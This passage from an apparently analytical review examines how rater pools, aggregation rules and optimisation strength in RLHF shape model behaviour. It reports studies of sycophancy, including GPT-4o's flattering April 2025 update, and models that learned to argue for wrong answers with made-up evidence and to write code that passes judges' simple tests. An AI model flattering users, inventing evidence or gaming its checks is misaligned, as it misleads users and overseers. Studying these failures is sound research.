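| One randomly chosen rating of each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating beat majority vote by 0.084, which is 2.4 times the 0.035 gap between women's and men's ratings. This is a fair comparison of handling with recruitment because both figures compare two trained models. The −0.242 figure compares a trained model with an untrained one, so it does not show that handling matters seven times as much as recruitment.

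The number of labels could explain part of that, because 5,475 labels give a model about three times as much data as 1,761. But the result for averaging suggests that the number of labels was not the main reason. Averaging also leaves one label per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping every label. The gap between averaging and majority vote is still 0.071, twice the gap between women and men.

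Averaging keeps some information that majority vote discards. Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5. Majority vote gives 2, as if nobody had objected, while averaging gives 3. So the result fits the argument that a minority's objections can help make a model safer, and that developers lose useful information when they delete those objections before training.

The 0.084 gap also partly reflects how few raters scored each answer, so it is partly a fact about the rater pool. With about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, there is often no majority. Two raters who disagree are tied, and so are three who all pick different points. The researchers broke ties at random, so "majority vote" often meant picking one person's rating at random, and it performed about as well as random choice. With 50 raters per answer, majority vote would be much less noisy, although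 it would still discard the minority's ratings.

The poor result for consensus (−0.039) is the hardest to interpret. If raters disagreed on about 85% of pairs, only about 260 pairs were left, and those were probably the most obvious cases. A model trained on 260 randomly chosen ratings might have done just as badly. Without that comparison, the result does not show that removing disagreement is itself harmful.

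The group comparisons, by contrast, might have shown larger gaps with more ratings from each group. They used at most half as many ratings as the full dataset for women and men, and about an eighth for white and Black participants. Models trained on less data usually change less from their starting point, so they have less room to differ from each other.

Two other choices by Ali and colleagues weakened the fall in toxicity about as much as changing the raters' sex did, or more. Reducing the five-point scale to agree or disagree shrank the fall from 0.242 to 0.198, although this also discarded the neutral ratings. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by only 0.159. Raters saw the two as separate, since they also rated as toxic about a fifth of the answers they called emotionally aware.

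The experiment suggests that what developers do with disagreement matters at least as much as whether men or women do the rating, though it does not support a precise ratio. It also covers only part of RLHF. It used DPO, which has no separate reward model, so it could not reveal the errors that arise when a policy learns to exploit one. The researchers tested only each model's single most likely answer to each prompt, so the results do not show whether a minority's preferred answer had become rare or had disappeared.

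They did try a form of reinforcement learning, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), on the two qualities together. It lowered toxicity by 0.020, compared with 0.159 for DPO on the same data. GRPO learns from new answers that the model generates during training. The paper explains how they turned people's ratings into rewards, but not how they assigned rewards to answers that nobody had rated. The weak result may come from how they rewarded those answers, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning with a good reward model.

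### Letting different people pick the model

Another way to study the pool of raters is to let different groups choose between finished models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", without instructions about what a good answer was. This produced 68,371 scored answers in 8,011 conversations.

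Two parts of the sample, one from the United States and one from the United Kingdom, roughly matched census figures for age, sex and ethnicity. But the sample as a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English and worked through Prolific.

Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities in a model on a scale up to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and opinions ranged widely. Varied raters therefore seem to matter most for the subjective part of a model's behaviour, though people who all want accuracy may still fail to recognise it.

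The models' ranking depended on who scored them. Compared with its overall rank, a small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, while a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Chance probably accounts for some of this, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

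In the sampling experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small panel chooses one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative samples, along with panels of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. Each panel chose the model it rated highest on average. The researchers then calculated how well that model suited the whole sample and the people whom the narrow panels had left out.

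Larger representative panels did better than smaller ones. In the United States, panels of 100 men did worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. The representative panels were at least as likely to reach any given level of average satisfaction. Panels drawn from one group generally chose models that suited people outside that group less well. This supports the case for diversity more directly than anything in the work of Ali and colleagues, because here the users' own ratings defined success.

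In one case, however, panels of 100 white Americans chose better models for the American population as a whole than representative panels did, although non-white participants were worse off. A plausible reason is that white participants were the majority. A panel drawn only from the majority can identify the majority's favourite with less noise, and the population average mostly reflects the majority. So a more diverse panel can lower average satisfaction while distributing it more fairly. This result challenges the claim that diverse pools benefit everyone, but it is consistent with defending them on grounds of fairness.

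No panel, however well recruited, could have satisfied everyone with a single model. Even the most popular model in the American sample was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. This figure may exaggerate the dissatisfaction, however, because someone who scores that model's answer 88 and another's 90 counts as preferring the other model despite being happy with both.

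The experiment also differs from RLHF in ways that could understate or overstate how well RLHF would satisfy people. The panels chose from 21 existing models, while training could have produced a compromise that was not on the list. But the panels used the average of people's scores, which reflects how strongly they feel, whereas the comparisons in standard RLHF do not. The panel members also seem to have come from the same few hundred people whose satisfaction the researchers measured, which would make every panel look somewhat better than it would with new users. The researchers did not train any models, so the study cannot show how much of a panel's influence would survive training.

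### Different countries' values

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained separate models for different countries without recruiting raters. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed nationally representative samples in 92 countries. Language models then turned each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 artificial comparisons.

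This avoids the main weaknesses of an online pool, since the survey reached people who would never sign up to rate chatbots. But it relies on language models to guess what a survey answer implies about a conversation, and some information was lost in the conversion. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% of the time using the artificial comparisons.

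Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested them on 900 dilemmas about topics such as merit pay and respect for hierarchy, with GPT-5 Mini as the judge. They compared the results with an older study of about 17,300 managers, which scores each country on nine cultural dimensions. Training reduced the average distance from the country's scores by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%.

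Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan compared answers from the trained and original models without knowing which was which. They chose the trained model's answers as more typical of their country's values about 66% of the time. The researchers had picked the prompts on which the two models differed most, so this is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. The evaluators were also judging what was typical of their country, so they could choose an answer they disliked.

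The trained models still differed much less than the countries did, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' scores. When Agarwal and colleagues used the same data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, it kept about 30%. The people and their values were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the training method. It is unclear why the other 70% was lost, but the artificial comparisons, the starting model and the judge could all have contributed.

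The tight clustering suggests that all five models may have moved in roughly the same direction. If so, much of each improvement might have come from moving away from the original model's American tendencies, and less from learning about Japan or Zimbabwe in particular. One check would be whether the model trained for Japan fits Japan better than the model trained for India does.

In a smaller test in the same study, Agarwal and colleagues trained on real raters' comparisons from Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected from people in five countries. This brought the model moderately closer to the country's profile for India, but not for Brazil. In the blind comparisons, Indian evaluators preferred the survey-based model to this one 62% of the time, while Brazilians were almost evenly split. Agarwal and colleagues think that datasets of this kind mostly record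 what people like in general-purpose answers. If so, recruiting Brazilians is not enough to teach a model Brazilian values, and researchers also have to ask them questions on which those values make a difference.

### Local knowledge and expertise

A few well-chosen raters can be enough when the question is one of knowledge. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers rate nine models' answers to 3,490 questions, mostly about their own cultures, on topics such as proverbs, etiquette and local dishes. Additional raters who checked a sample agreed closely with the original ones (alpha of 0.84 to 0.92, compared with 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity). One native speaker can usually tell when an answer confuses another culture's etiquette with theirs, so adding hundreds more raters would change little.

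Training on these ratings with DPO helped most of the models. GPT-4o scored their answers from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1's score on Chinese questions rose from 3.8 to 4.9, but the score of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on Japanese questions barely moved, from 2.34 to 2.35. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preferences about it can help. Ratings can show which of a model's answers is better, but if the model knows almost nothing about Japan, none of its answers will be good.

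This doesn't prove that native raters make the difference, because the questions changed along with the raters. The study included a comparison with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a general-purpose dataset of human ratings that required fluency from those who rated answers in languages other than English. Gemma 2, a Google model, scored 6.9 on the Chinese questions after training on the culture-specific ratings, 6.1 after training on the Chinese part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and 6.5 with neither. People who knew Chinese had rated both datasets, so the gap probably has more to do with the material they rated than with the raters themselves.

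Guo and colleagues built each training pair from the best and worst of nine models' answers, and those models included GPT-4o and others much larger than the ones being trained. Some of the improvement may also have come from training on a stronger model's answers, and people with no special knowledge could have picked out some of those answers.

Experiments with professional raters have the same difficulty, because a training set rated only by experts cannot show what their expertise added. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used people with relevant degrees for scientific questions and software engineers for code. *Eeyore* (2025) applied expertise to a narrower task, training a chatbot to imitate a person with depression. Ten counsellors and senior psychology students chose the more realistic of two replies, with a clear preference 82% of the time, and 250 of their 317 judgements went into a final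 round of DPO. To measure the effect of expertise, the researchers would also need laypeople to judge the same replies, and would have to train a second model on the laypeople's choices.

Comparing different raters' labels is a useful first step. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural models sound in 47 languages, used three raters per language from an outside vendor and hired one expert for each of 43 languages to check them. The comparison exposed severe errors and blind spots. However, the experts had also been trained closely and repeatedly and had given feedback on the guidelines, so some of their advantage may have come from better instruction, which a developer could offer to ordinary raters too. Models trained on the two sets of labels also might not behave differently, since scattered mistakes may average out in training.

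### What a decisive experiment would vary

Ali and colleagues changed the raters while keeping one rule for handling disagreement, and changed the rule while keeping one pool of raters, but they never changed both together. Their experiments therefore don't test the central question in the dispute, which is whether a more varied pool still helps after standard training has merged its members' views.

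The effect of changing the raters depends on how strongly the model is optimised. Suppose two groups always prefer opposite answers, and the starting model gives both equally often. If the smaller group grows from 20% to 40% of the raters, the ideal policy under weak optimisation (τ at 1) gives that group's preferred answer 40% of the time instead of 20%. Under strong optimisation (τ at 0.1), the same change raises the figure from about one in a million to 1.7%. An experimenter would therefore conclude that rater diversity hardly matters if they tested only strong optimisation, or that it works exactly as intended if they tested only weak optimisation.

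A decisive experiment would therefore fix the prompts, pairs of answers, instructions and number of ratings, and independently vary the pool of raters, the rule and τ. The pools would be a typical vendor's workers, a representative sample, a sample with extra members of small groups, and specialists. The rules could include majority vote and keeping every rating. The experiment would vary τ using a separate reward model, so that the results apply to RLHF as developers practise it. The mixtures should be realistic, and the prompts should include ordinary requests as well as divisive ones.

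The experiment would also need to measure how much models trained on ratings from two random halves of the same pool differ by chance. A difference between men's and women's models means something only if it is larger than that. The judges should be new people from every group concerned, and they should compare the models without knowing which is which. For factual questions, the experimenters should check the models against known answers, because judges who share the raters' misconceptions would approve of a model that had learned them.

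The ratings for such an experiment would not be very expensive. If each of four pools supplied five raters for each of 2,000 pairs, the experiment would need 40,000 comparisons. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, these would cost $52,000, plus specialists' higher fees and the cost of training.

If neglected groups liked the representative pool's models more under every rule and every value of τ, that would support most of what RLHF's defenders claim. If the benefit appeared only when the rule kept minority ratings or when optimisation was weak, recruiting new raters without changing the method would waste much of the money.

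## Experiments on errors that raters share or that training adds

More varied raters can cancel biases that differ between groups, but not a bias that most people share or errors that training adds after the raters have finished. The most studied shared bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user. It is a leading suspected cause of sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

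### Do raters reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants trained on human feedback and found that all of them deferred to users. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the researchers replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

To see whether ratings could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human ratings from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being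 preferred by more than about six percentage points. But if the starting model agrees half the time and τ is 0.1, even a 55% preference for agreement would make the ideal policy agree 88% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between two answers to a user who had stated a misconception. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed persuasively. Most crowdworkers preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers had no internet access, and they were judging answers to someone else, so they were not defending a belief they had just expressed. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had asked a model for sycophantic answers and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sycophantic answers can fool people than that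 people usually see answers this persuasive.

Five people judged each pair. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's choices as one possible fix. Condorcet's theorem implies that this helps only where each person is more likely than not to choose the truth.

A newer audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found that raters' preference for agreement was weak and uneven. It used an AI model to place answers on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing, then checked whether the answers raters preferred were more agreeable than the alternatives. It also recorded whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic.

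| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Crowdworkers playing the user | Visitors to a public site that compares models | People in five countries |
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
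| Difference, invalid moral claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate, since raters in all three datasets favoured agreement with valid factual claims. A reward model could still wrongly learn from it that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking a dataset's balance before training and giving more weight to cases where the user needs correcting. Developers could do both without replacing any raters.

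The results for invalid moral claims are more worrying, at least in Chatbot Arena. They also provide some support for using more varied raters, because the dataset with raters from five countries showed almost no overall preference for agreement. This is partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of its pairs, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF. But if its raters had favoured agreement as strongly as HH-RLHF's when the answers differed, the overall preference would still have been about five points.

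The audit can't show that the raters' diversity caused the rest, because the three datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's visitors may have picked whatever they personally liked, while Community Alignment's raters may have thought more about values. They cite an analysis of four datasets by Cheng and colleagues that also found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers. To learn whether people of different backgrounds are equally fond of flattery, researchers would need to show each group the same answers, some agreeing with the user and some correcting them.

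### When training amplifies agreement

Raters' preference for answers that agree with the user does not always make a model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model increasingly flattered users' work and repeated their mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

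Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with a false belief. They start from the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/τ)/Z. This multiplier averages 1 across the starting model's answers. The change in how often any behaviour occurs is therefore the covariance between the behaviour and the multiplier. Agreement increases if agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers, and falls if they tend to have smaller ones. (The paper writes β for 1/τ, so a large β means strong optimisation.)

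Suppose every answer either agrees with the user's false belief or corrects it, and the starting model agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/τ) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its corrections. Then:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Whether training raises or lowers agreement depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀, but the size of the change also depends on the starting model. If m₁ is twice m₀, a model that agrees 30% of the time will agree 46% of the time after training, while one that agrees 1% of the time will reach only 2%. So training amplifies a tendency already present, and teaching the starting model to be confident about facts is one way to limit the increase.

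With weak optimisation (a large τ), agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average score. With strong optimisation, rare answers with very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Of the corrections, 95% score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually well explained, score 3, so corrections average 0.15. With τ at 1, agreement rises from 50% to 58%. With τ at 0.5, it falls to 26%, because the few excellent corrections now outweigh all the agreeing answers. A few flattering answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect. Stronger optimisation therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy, which may help explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

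### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues next ask which ratings would give agreeing answers the higher average score. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction matter directly here. For each such pair, take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average over the starting model's answers:

B(x) = average of log[P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correction preferred)]

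They call B the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, each of these logarithms equals the difference between two scores. B is then exactly the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections, and a positive B means that weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 63% of comparisons, but B is −0.16 because the heavy losses outweigh the many modest wins. An auditor who only counts wins could therefore predict the wrong direction.

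Real choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but a large enough B still guarantees that agreeing answers get the higher average score. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, any B above 0.22 is large enough. A B of 0.22 corresponds to agreeing answers winning about 55.5% of comparisons, if every pair is alike.

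Changing the pool of raters can change B. But the bias is towards whatever the user believes, not towards one side of an issue, so B could be positive both for a user who greatly overestimates the crime rate and for one who greatly underestimates it. Recruiting equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would not remove the bias if both groups like to see a user supported. To reduce B, the new raters would have to be more willing to see a user corrected, and demographic variety doesn't guarantee that.

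### Testing real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They used trivia and general-knowledge questions where the user suggested an answer or challenged the assistant's. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They compared the average scores that the reward models gave the two sets.

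The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On the remaining 60–70%, corrections generally scored higher, so these reward models did not simply reward agreement.

The figure of 30–40% may overestimate how often the reward models rewarded errors. The researchers gave the language model different instructions for each set of answers, so the agreeing answers may also have been warmer or more assertive. The researchers also did not control for length. Some prompts had no misconception to correct. One published example asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue, and in one template the user suggests the correct answer. The reward models were also small, and large developers may have better ones.

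A second test used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts into those where the reward model gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user than to other answers, and those where it did not. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second, as the theory predicts.

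Some of this match was unavoidable, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select the answers. But they measured the gap on one model's answers and selected from another's, so the gap doesn't seem to be specific to one set of answers. They also found that a language model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. None of these tests varied the raters, so they cannot show how much of the gap a different pool would remove.

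### People who rate answers to their own questions

Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared beliefs matter much, models will be more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts. For example, someone who asks why muscle turns into fat probably believes that it does, while a stranger rating the answers is less likely to believe it.

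Suppose 30% of people hold a misconception, and only they write prompts that express it. They prefer an answer that agrees with the misconception 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers that answer 30% of the time. If the people who write these prompts also rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If randomly chosen people rate them instead, it wins 45%. With τ at 0.1 and a starting model that agrees half the time, the ideal policy agrees almost always in the first case and 12% of the time in the second. Separating the people who ask from the people who rate would fix the problem in this example, even if every rater came from the same town.

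If the conjecture is true, sycophancy comes partly from the choice of raters, as RLHF's defenders claim. That would also be a reason to be cautious about training on users' choices between two answers, because those users wrote the prompts.

Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, and the existing evidence is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But across all claims, the preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment sometimes preferred agreement with a stranger's misconception, so judging answers to one's own prompts cannot be the whole cause. A direct test would have each prompt's author and several strangers compare the same answers, then train separate models on the two groups' choices.

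### Penalising agreement

If developers cannot remove the bias from the ratings, they can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, τ · log(m₁ / m₀))

This is the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt. When every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction, λ is 1 for any τ. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, λ is 0.33 when τ is 1; when τ is 0.5, training already reduces agreement, so λ is zero. Among policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy from ordinary RLHF, so it keeps as much as possible of what the raters taught the model.

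The penalty has a modest aim, since it allows the trained model to endorse a false belief as often as the starting model does, even if that is 40% of the time. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, including agreement by leaving out an objection, and someone who knows which of the users' beliefs are false. Training might still produce answers that endorse a false belief in ways the program misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest using one average penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

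They did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is still unknown whether the smallest possible penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

Replacing human raters with an AI model would not necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write instructions for an AI judge to grade answers on 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, the instructions were to reward answers that avoid correcting users, even when the users are factually wrong. For each quality, the researchers trained one small Llama model to show more of it and another to show less. After 1,000 steps, the model trained to show more of the quality inappropriately agreed more often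 than its counterpart in all 20 pairs. The average difference had grown from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to about three.

The researchers deliberately looked for qualities likely to cause this problem, but randomly chosen qualities produced differences in both directions. So the experiment shows that AI judges can introduce a bias towards agreement, but not that they usually do. Some sycophancy also depends on what a model knows about the user. Putting a short profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by seven points on average across 14 finished models, without further training.

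### Wrong answers that people approve

Models can win undeserved approval in ways other than agreeing with the rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing in general. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were right.

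They trained two models of 7 billion parameters, using three different rewards. For the reading task, one reward model had learned from people who judged answers and arguments without a time limit, and another from visitors to Chatbot Arena. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people usually judge programs by writing a few simple tests.

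Other people then judged the models' answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a practice round. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly computing and engineering students, and kept ten. Judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program, and earned bonuses for being right.

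| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena visitors | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

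Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors after the model was trained, so the approval did not come from a few gullible ones. They didn't try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and the evidence it made up was more plausible. In one case it made up figures about the economic benefits of open-access journals, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges had to rely on tests. One faulty program passed all four of its judge's tests but only 27% of the full set.

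Nobody had asked for misleading answers, so this study is stronger evidence about ordinary RLHF than Sharma and colleagues' experiment with deliberately persuasive falsehoods. But it involved small models and two difficult tasks, and the programming result comes from simulated human ratings. Those ratings matched individual judges nearly as well as judges matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but real ratings might have taught the model something different.

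### Would better raters have resisted?

The judges had only three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary pace takes about fifteen. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. People with so little time have to rely on how convincing an argument sounds, and RLHF made the arguments sound more convincing.

Giving raters unlimited time was not enough to prevent errors from increasing. The reward model trained on their judgments led to at least as large an increase as the one trained on Chatbot Arena data. But these raters had judged arguments by humans and GPT-4, while the reward model scored arguments by a small Llama model. The raters might have rejected the Llama model's invented evidence if they had been asked to judge it. The judges who tested the finished model were short of time, so their results do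 not show whether people with more time would have been misled.

Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximise actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers fooled people much less than those of models trained on the other rewards. So the choice of reward, not reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more misleading. Three to five people per question, working without time limits, had supplied the correct answers for the reading task, and people had also written the full sets of tests for the programs. A developer could therefore have got a much better signal from real people on these tasks.

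Having four people spend 15 minutes each on one question would be expensive, though. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for three minutes' work on a reading question. At that rate, the four people's work would cost $30 to $60, compared with about $1.30 for an ordinary human comparison. Developers could reserve such checks for questions where mistakes matter most, or for answers that hurried raters and the reward model rate differently.

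How developers combine raters' work could matter as much as how many raters they hire. In the pilot study, each person wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program. If only two of ten people find the fault in a program, a majority vote approves it, but the program fails if the developer pools their tests and requires it to pass them all. Diversity helps more when tests are pooled, because people who think of different tests catch different faults. Pooling could also work for reading questions if raters pointed to the sentence that contradicts an answer, so that other people could check it.

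The experiment did not compare judges of different abilities, a limitation noted in the paper. It also did not address answers that no group of people can check at a reasonable cost. For those, developers would need tools that help people find the errors.

### Errors that no rater made

Wen and colleagues distinguish between what developers want, what people approve of, and what the reward model scores highly. Their experiment was mainly about the gap between the first two. The gap between the last two causes reward overoptimisation, in which training exploits mistakes in the reward model that no rater made. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which later researchers usually cite for the finding that too much optimisation against a reward model makes answers worse.

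Suppose a reward model gives 10 extra points to any answer that ends with a certain meaningless phrase. The starting model writes the phrase once in 1,000 answers, so raters have probably never compared an answer that contains it. The ideal policy writes it in 0.7% of answers when τ is 5, 13% when τ is 2, and 96% when τ is 1. A larger or more varied pool of raters would not prevent this unless some of them saw the phrase.

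This error is fairly easy to correct, however, because almost anyone would reject the phrase on sight. Developers can strengthen the KL penalty or collect fresh ratings of the policy's new answers. Fresh ratings work much less well against persuasive falsehoods, because the people giving them can be persuaded too. The choice of repair may therefore depend more on how visible an error is than on whether it began with the raters or in training.

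Sharma and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of how much a better reward signal can do. For the misconceptions that were hardest to recognise, they selected the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. With Claude 2's reward model, the selected answers were sycophantic for about 75% of the misconceptions. With a perfect judge, which chose a truthful answer whenever there was one, the figure was about 25%. That judge would have prevented about two thirds of the failures, and the rest occurred because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. They also reduced sycophancy without new ratings, by adding a request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model scored.

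### When a reward model contradicts its own ratings

Reward models can depart from the ratings they learned from. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a public 435-million-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF with an earlier version that had not seen this data. Training raised the share of the dataset's 160,800 pairs on which the model scored the raters' choice higher from 57% to 74%. On the other 26%, the trained model still scored the rejected answer higher. These included pairs the earlier version had scored correctly, which made up 8% of the dataset.

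Much of that apparent failure of the method probably comes from the ratings. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and in 73% of pairs its labels favoured neither answer. Where they did favour one, it matched the raters' choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. Some of the raters' choices may therefore have been careless or arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may also share a bias, since both may have learned from similar text.

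A larger reward model doesn't seem to solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues report that one with 52 billion parameters, about 120 times as many, correctly predicted only about 72% of the choices in the same dataset that it had not seen in training. If raters would split almost evenly on many pairs, no model can reliably predict those choices. Developers could have several people rate each pair to find the ones that split raters, then give those pairs less weight. The extra raters could be the same kind of people as the original ones.

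Other errors seem to come from the reward model. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword a random 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the original ratings fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13% when the raters' preferred answer became less positive, and by about as much when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small. Nobody asked people to compare the reworded answers, so some raters might also have preferred the other answer after the rewording.

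The researchers recommend labelling the features of each answer before training, so that developers can check whether an irrelevant feature tends to appear with the one they want. For example, if helpful answers in the data are usually cheerful, developers can add pairs where a blunt answer is more helpful, and the same raters could judge them.

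## What happened in deployed systems

Popular chatbots have far more users than any company could hire as raters, and some developers have used those users' reactions to train models or to choose between versions. If RLHF failed mainly because too few people do the rating, these models should have been among the best behaved. Deployment gives messier evidence than an experiment would, because companies usually change several things at once and publish only part of what they know.

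### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

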